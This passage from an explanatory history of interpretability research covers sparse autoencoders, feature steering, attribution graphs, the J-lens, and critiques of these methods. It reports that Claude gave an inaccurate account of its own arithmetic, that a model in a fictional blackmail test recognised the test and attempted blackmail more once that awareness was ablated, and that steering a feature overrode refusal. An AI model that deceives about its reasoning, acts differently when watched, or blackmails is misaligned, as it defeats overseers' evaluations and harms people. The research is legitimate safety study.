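In 2023 Olah remarked that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem". *Towards Monosemanticity*, which he drafted with two colleagues, explains the reasoning more cautiously. It argues that much of the field's work would now depend on a "difficult engineering and scaling problem", and that the leading AI companies have a lot of experience with such problems.

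Until then, more computing power had done little to help researchers understand polysemantic neurons. They could look at more examples of what activated a neuron, but often no single description fitted them all. Sparse autoencoders gave them a loss to reduce, and they could usually expect more detailed results from training a larger dictionary on more activations. Small-scale versions also needed little enough computing power that researchers outside the large companies could test variations of the method.

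Sparse autoencoders would be expensive to train for large models. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 directions per neuron, or a million directions in total. Each direction would need 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the autoencoder for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the language model itself.

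The team could not yet be sure that the rest of the problem was only engineering, because they had no dependable measure of whether a dictionary contained the right features. They relied instead on manual inspection, reconstruction error and statistics about how often features were active. A lower loss meant that the autoencoder was doing better at its training task, which was only a proxy for understanding the model.

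### The scale-up of 2024

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They used the residual stream halfway through the model instead of an MLP layer. The residual stream has fewer dimensions, so training takes less compute, and they expected to find abstract features there. They also hoped to partly avoid the problem of features spread over several layers.

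Researchers first ran smaller experiments to decide how to use their computing budget. The computing needed for training is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With the best combination of the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same proportion. Researchers could now plan the training of sparse autoencoders with the kind of curve they had long used for language models.

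The team trained three dictionaries. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest one split into more specific features in the other two, as the last column of the table shows.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features | Features in place of "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

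Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead features may just be extremely rare. Even so, the largest dictionary had such a high proportion of dead features that Amodei's 2025 figure of over 30 million may overstate how many were found. If about 12 million features were in use and the model contains a billion, which is Amodei's guess for even a small model, the share found would be closer to 1% than 3%.

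Randomly chosen features were again easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so the autoencoder was not just reproducing individual neurons. The features were also much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. Many responded to the same subject in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text.

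One feature activated on a misspelled variable in a short program, where "right" was written as "rihgt". It activated on this misspelling in three programming languages but not in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs, so it seems to represent errors in code.

Templeton and colleagues also estimated how large a dictionary must be to include a given concept. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when it appeared about once in N tokens, or slightly less often, where N was the number of working features in the dictionary. With 12 million working features, that means roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features for the same chance. The team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though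 Claude could list them all.

If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computing needed depends on both the number of features and the amount of data, so ten times as many features would take about a hundred times as much computing. More computing could therefore advance the work fairly predictably, but the amount needed would rise steeply.

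Other companies scaled up the method in the same year. OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, using the variant that keeps only the k largest values. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so other researchers could study features without training their own autoencoders.

### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature

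The most widely known result from Claude 3 Sonnet came from changing a feature while the model was running. If a feature's current value is f and its direction is d, researchers can set it to a new value v by replacing the activation x with

x′ = x + (v − f)d.

The rest of the model then continues from x′. Researchers call this steering.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. When Templeton and colleagues held it at 10 times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version steered this way, called "Golden Gate Claude".

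Steering the feature for code errors had more specific effects. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a program that had no errors. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude ignored a real error and gave the output the program would have produced without the error. Steering could also override the model's training. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but it wrote one when the researchers increased the value of a feature for scam emails.

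In a few cases, the team tried to get the same effects without a dictionary. They subtracted activations on examples without a concept from activations on examples with it, then steered along the difference. This mostly failed where SAE features had worked, but they used only a handful of examples, and more might have given better directions.

These experiments show that the directions influence the model in ways that fit their labels. This is stronger evidence than a list of matching passages, but it doesn't establish that the labels describe everything the features respond to. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues also found that weaker activations were less specific and occurred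 for other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They considered this less important because strong activations affect the model's output most. But steering at 10 times the normal maximum tests the feature at a strength it never reaches on its own, so it is poor evidence about what the much more common weak activations mean.

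## Following a computation through features, 2025 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a list of the features active on each token, but such a list does not show how the model computes its output. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and its active features include "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". The model may have gone from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to the answer, or it may have memorized the answer from a similar sentence, with "Texas" active but having no effect on the output. To tell which, researchers need to know how the features influence one another.

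Sparse autoencoders make this hard to work out because each one describes the activations at a single point in the model. MLP layers lie between the "Dallas" feature at one layer and the "Texas" feature at a later one, so researchers would have to follow the influence through thousands of neurons, most of which they could not interpret.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP layer. It receives the same input as the layer and predicts the layer's output through a large set of sparse features. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

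a = JumpReLU(W_e x)

ŷ = W_d a.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimizes the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most entries of *a* at zero.

A sparse autoencoder has almost the same equations as a transcoder, but it is trained to reproduce its own input. It shows what an activation contains, while a transcoder replaces the layer's computation of y from x. Each transcoder feature adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to the feature's strength, so researchers can trace influence from one feature to another without tracing it through the layer's neurons.

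Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

ŷ at layer ℓ = the sum, over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ, of W_d(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′).

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version did not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter explanation is easier to read but less accurate.

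### Building a graph for one prompt

The method, published by Anthropic in March 2025, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. It has six steps:

1. Build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the neurons in every MLP layer.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, so that each head's shares of attention become fixed numbers. Do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream.
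3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the original layer's output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

Without the second and third steps, the replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues first tried the method on a small 18-layer model. With their largest transcoder for it, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was more than 80% confident.

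With the frozen values and error terms, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms correct any remaining difference.

Freezing makes the fourth step simple arithmetic. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) measures how closely the direction it writes matches the direction the target reads. If the information comes from an earlier token, the weight also includes the frozen attention. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, before JumpReLU applies the threshold.

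Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, the researchers convert the contributions to each target into positive shares that add up to one. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path, and adding up all the paths from a source gives its total influence. If A is now the table of shares, the totals are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

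A covers direct connections, A² covers two-step paths, and so on, while I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

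In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and another from "capital" to features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both led to a group the researchers labelled "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

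The table shows how such contributions might add up for one "say Austin" feature. The numbers are invented, but the connections follow the graph.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" (direct) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.4 |

The total is 4.0, so with a threshold of 3 the feature is active. Without the contribution from "Texas", the total is 2.0 and the feature stays off. "Dallas" directly contributes 10% of the total. If it also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path through "Texas" adds 0.8 × 50% = 40%, for a total influence of 50%.

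Lindsey and colleagues then tested the explanation in Claude itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features by pushing them to negative values, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it answer with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers recorded the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced "Sacramento". The two-step computation therefore affects the answer, although the memorized link also contributes.

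### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Because language models produce one token at a time, the researchers tested whether Claude plans rhymes in advance or looks for one only at the end of each line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line about hunger ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude began the second line.

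These features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which leads up to the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no features for the words it planned.

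Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths in the graph. One estimated the size of the answer, at around 92, and the other computed that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was not the method the graph showed.

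The team also studied why Claude sometimes invents facts. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. In one case, Claude appeared to make up the title of a researcher's paper because the researcher's name was familiar enough to turn off this default, even though the model lacked the information to answer.

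Few of these mechanisms would have been easy to guess from Claude's answers. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, which makes the tests more convincing. But they say the published cases are a biased sample, because they chose ones where the method had worked.

### How often it worked and how long it took

The researchers report satisfying insight, by their own judgment, on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

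When the method worked, a trained researcher could spot key mechanisms in less than ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing that understanding could take longer. Lindsey and colleagues consider this drastically faster than starting a new research project for each behavior. Researchers could now study a new prompt without first guessing which components mattered, and without a set of matched sentences like those Wang's team had used to find the Mary-and-John circuit.

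Researchers still have to train the transcoder first, but they can then use it for any number of prompts. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger estimate is 18 times the smaller, but it is also for a transcoder with 2.5 times as many features, trained on three times as much text.

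Most of the interpretation stayed manual, because automatic labels were less reliable than human ones and no automatic method of grouping features worked well enough. Labels were also easy to get wrong. In the addition study, Ameisen's team thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented "6 + 9". They caught the error because they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but such a complete check is impossible for a feature related to harmful requests, for example.

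Soon after Amodei's essay of April 2025, Anthropic released the tools as an open-source library written by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The company had already used them on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The library works with models that already have transcoders, according to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. This let researchers outside Anthropic check and improve the method, but they could not use it to check the findings about Claude, whose weights are not public.

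### What the graphs leave out

The biggest gap comes from freezing attention. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how an induction head finds "Sally", which is by matching the word before it. Researchers had explained this matching in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method is a kind of step backward here.

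The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Claude chose "B" for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to features on the correct option but did not show how the model had recognized that option as correct. Lieberum's team had faced much the same question when they studied Chinchilla's attention heads directly.

Error terms hide other steps, because nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. When a request for malicious software used scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be part of the explanation. To explain why Claude invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. They found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan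 with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", so they already had to suspect what was missing.

Finally, the replacement model may compute the same output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good enough to suggest experiments. But when they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. Their tests of individual explanations were also coarse, because they usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layer where the change had the most effect.

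Lindsey and colleagues think the method could reveal a hidden problem by luck but would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

### Reading unspoken words with the J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which described a way to see intermediate steps using fewer resources. They looked for concepts that a model could put into words but had not yet put into its output.

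They started from an older technique called the logit lens, which takes the residual stream in the middle of the model and converts it into scores for every token, as if it came from the last layer. This works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information differently. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference with a table of numbers for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

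Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a derivative, which measures how much the final stream changes if someone nudges the earlier one slightly. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average shows what an activation generally disposes the model to say, without the details of one context. The lens then gives

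lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the result and W_U is the model's own table for turning the final stream into token scores. The output is a ranked list of words.

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 at a later layer, and finally the answer, 49. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the prompt or the output.

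Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, typically at most 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of its variation.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Their main test of whether this small part matters resembles the swap of Texas for California. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider before it can answer "8". "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. The researchers exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors, so that strengths of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3, and left the rest of the activation alone. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

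They repeated this swap with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The questions were fixed in advance, so these rates are better evidence of how common such steps are than the Dallas example.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the first swap didn't work merely because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8", since both swaps should then have worked at the same layers. In another experiment, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens and divided it into a part in the J-space and a remainder, which contained most of the variation. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of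 trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space at later layers.

Much of what the model does seems to bypass the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model is using a word that appears there.

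The lens also had a possible use in safety testing. In a fictional scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The original result had made the model look safer than it was, although it still refused in most runs after the ablation.

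### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They also note that a transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors, or of the loops through which the workspace sends information back to them.

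Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the team revised its report partly in response. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, concludes that the findings neither show that Claude has subjective experiences nor rule them out.

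The swap results do not depend on the comparison with the brain. However, the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the model represents numbers in a form the lens does not capture.

The J-lens's main advantage for the pace of research is that it needs no transcoder. Researchers calculate one table per layer from 1,000 texts, and every direction comes with a word, which removes much of the labelling. However, they learn less about the computation. The lens can show that "spider" was present and a swap can show that it mattered, but neither shows how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider". For that, researchers still have to trace the connections and work out what they mean.

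## Where sparse features fell short, 2024 to 2026

Attribution graphs need error terms because transcoders, like sparse autoencoders, leave part of a model's activations unexplained. If that part consisted only of features too rare for the dictionary to include, larger dictionaries would keep shrinking it, and the remaining work would be the engineering problem that Olah had described in 2023. Starting in 2024, researchers tested this assumption and several others behind the method. They found that larger dictionaries did not fix some faults and made others worse.

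### The error that larger dictionaries leave behind

To measure what an autoencoder misses, researchers usually run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and calculate

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model).

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeros damage the model so much. If the three losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 95%, but the extra loss of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40%. Cunningham and colleagues had measured damage of roughly that size in a small model.

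OpenAI's researchers found in 2024 that as their dictionaries grew, the reconstruction error fell toward a level above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what was left, which they called dark matter. They took about 247,000 activations, mostly using published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and split each one into three parts:

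x = x̂ + Bx + r.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and Bx is the best prediction of the error from the original activation x using a single table of weights, B. The remainder, r, is the part of the error that no such table can predict.

Bx, a linear function of the model's activations x, explained between 15% and 72% of the autoencoders' error, depending on the dictionary. It would have explained almost none if the error were random noise, so the autoencoders were consistently failing to reproduce whole groups of directions. A similar function usually predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. Large autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

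The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which is consistent with it containing features that a larger dictionary can learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries that differed in size by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features per token did not change. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A slower, more thorough search for the best combination of existing features reduced the total error a little but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

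The model also appears to use what is in r, because adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The researchers suspect that r contains nonlinear combinations of features, which a sum of fixed directions cannot express. Their evidence is indirect, and in some other layers r shrank a little with larger dictionaries. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries alone would complete the list of features.

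Later tests weakened one early criticism of reconstruction errors. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size to its activations. Other researchers then compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, and found no such difference.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If a model has one true set of features and the method finds it, changing the seed should change only the order of the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations in the same order.

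They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their average similarity. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

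For a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia 160M, an average of about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were on average harder to interpret, but many were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The closest match in the other dictionary was a very different feature, which responded to short pieces of longer words, often in languages other than English. A single training run therefore misses readable features that another run would find.

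Dictionaries trained from different random seeds became more alike with longer training, but less alike as the number of features grew. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty on the sum of the activations. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with this penalty give more stable results than those that keep only the k largest values, although the newer method avoids understating features' strengths.

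Counting features is a less reliable way to measure progress if two runs on the same activations produce mostly different lists. Neither list can then be the definitive set of features the model uses, so dividing a list's length by an estimated total number of features does not give the share of the model that researchers have explained. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a feature dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations.

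### The feature for S that missed "short"

Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several, as happened to "San Francisco" in Claude 3 Sonnet. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l, and anyone looking for the letter could use both. They also found a worse form, which they named absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on particular examples it should cover.

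The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another. For example, every "short" token also starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a strength of 1. A dictionary can store them separately, or it can store a direction for "short" that includes the one for "starts with S". Because every dictionary direction must have length 1, the combined direction needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41.

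| Dictionary | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | S (1) | S (1) and "short" (1) | 2 |
| Absorption | S (1) | "short, including S" (1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features, which the autoencoder recovered perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the other two intact.

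In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the fourth layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such tokens. It was not active on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the direction for S as the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the residual stream as the first feature usually did.

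To check that the model was using this contribution, the researchers ablated the "short" feature. This lowered the score of the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. When they removed the S direction from the feature and ablated it again, the effect disappeared.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds trained by other groups, and was more common in the larger and sparser ones. The study counted only clear cases, in which the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature activated in its place, so the true rates are probably higher.

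A person who reads a feature's strongest examples will not notice absorption, because the list leaves out the examples where the feature failed to activate. Someone who monitored a model with a feature for deception could miss a kind of deception that has its own more specific feature.

In 2025 a variant called the Matryoshka autoencoder reduced the problem. It trains nested dictionaries together, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the more specific features in the larger ones. A deeper difficulty is that there may be no right level of detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the directions in another's dictionary. This split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest that researchers either look for better units another way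 or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders much as Adebayo's team had tested saliency maps. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations.

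The researchers had a language model describe a sample of features, as Cunningham and colleagues had done, and then tested the descriptions. The model had to judge from a description alone whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and several standard measures of reconstruction were also similar.

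A random network has learned nothing, but every occurrence of "cat" still enters it as the same list of numbers. Later layers therefore contain a recognizable pattern for "cat", which an autoencoder can find. Describing that pattern as "the word cat" is correct and scores well. In a control experiment that gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random list, the scores fell to about chance.

The two kinds of features did differ in how many different tokens activated them. In trained networks, a typical feature's strongest activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues had seen much the same in their shuffled one-layer model. Their scores had differed clearly between the trained and shuffled models. Heap and colleagues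 also found a gap in their smallest model, but it narrowed in larger ones.

The test therefore shows that a high average score is not reliable evidence that features reflect what a model has learned. It does not weaken the evidence from interventions, such as replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones to make Claude answer "Sacramento", because a random network has no sensible answers to change.

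### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even an imperfect dictionary could be worth having if it helped with practical tasks. For most such tasks researchers already had simpler methods, above all the linear probe, which calculates

score = w·x + b

from an activation x. It learns the weights w and the constant b from examples that people have labelled. A probe can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If SAE features match the concepts that a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to make that mistake and should cope better with unfamiliar data.

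In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests from users. The harder test set came from sources not used in training. It included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) that were absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

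The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary linear probe reached 0.999 even on the harder set. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples, though about 20 together could. Those features also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

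The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where it ranked roughly 5% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.1%. Some of the information about harmful intent was evidently in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or basketball players. For each task, they selected whichever of five standard methods did best on a validation set. They then repeated the selection with probes on SAE features added to the choices. An SAE probe did best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the selected methods' average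 performance on new examples.

The researchers expected SAE features to do better under difficult conditions, but the features gave no meaningful average improvement when training sets were small, had very few positive examples, or contained wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

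A Stanford University group (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the models work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge earns no credit if it ignores the question.

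Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means further training of the model. SAE features also lost to one of the plainest possible steering directions:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

Finding the direction requires labelled examples, but the researchers used only 144 per concept, which a language model wrote for less than a cent in total. The direction also detected concepts better than SAE features did. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024, when similar differences mostly failed to steer Claude, though they used only a handful of examples.

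*AxBench* took its concepts from the labels of the autoencoders' own features, so every concept should have had a matching feature. Inaccurate labels may explain why the features steered poorly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised examples to help select and label features, which then did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. This shows that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than *AxBench* had found. But finding them took labelled data, and autoencoders had been attractive mainly because they need none.

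### Google DeepMind's decision and the defence

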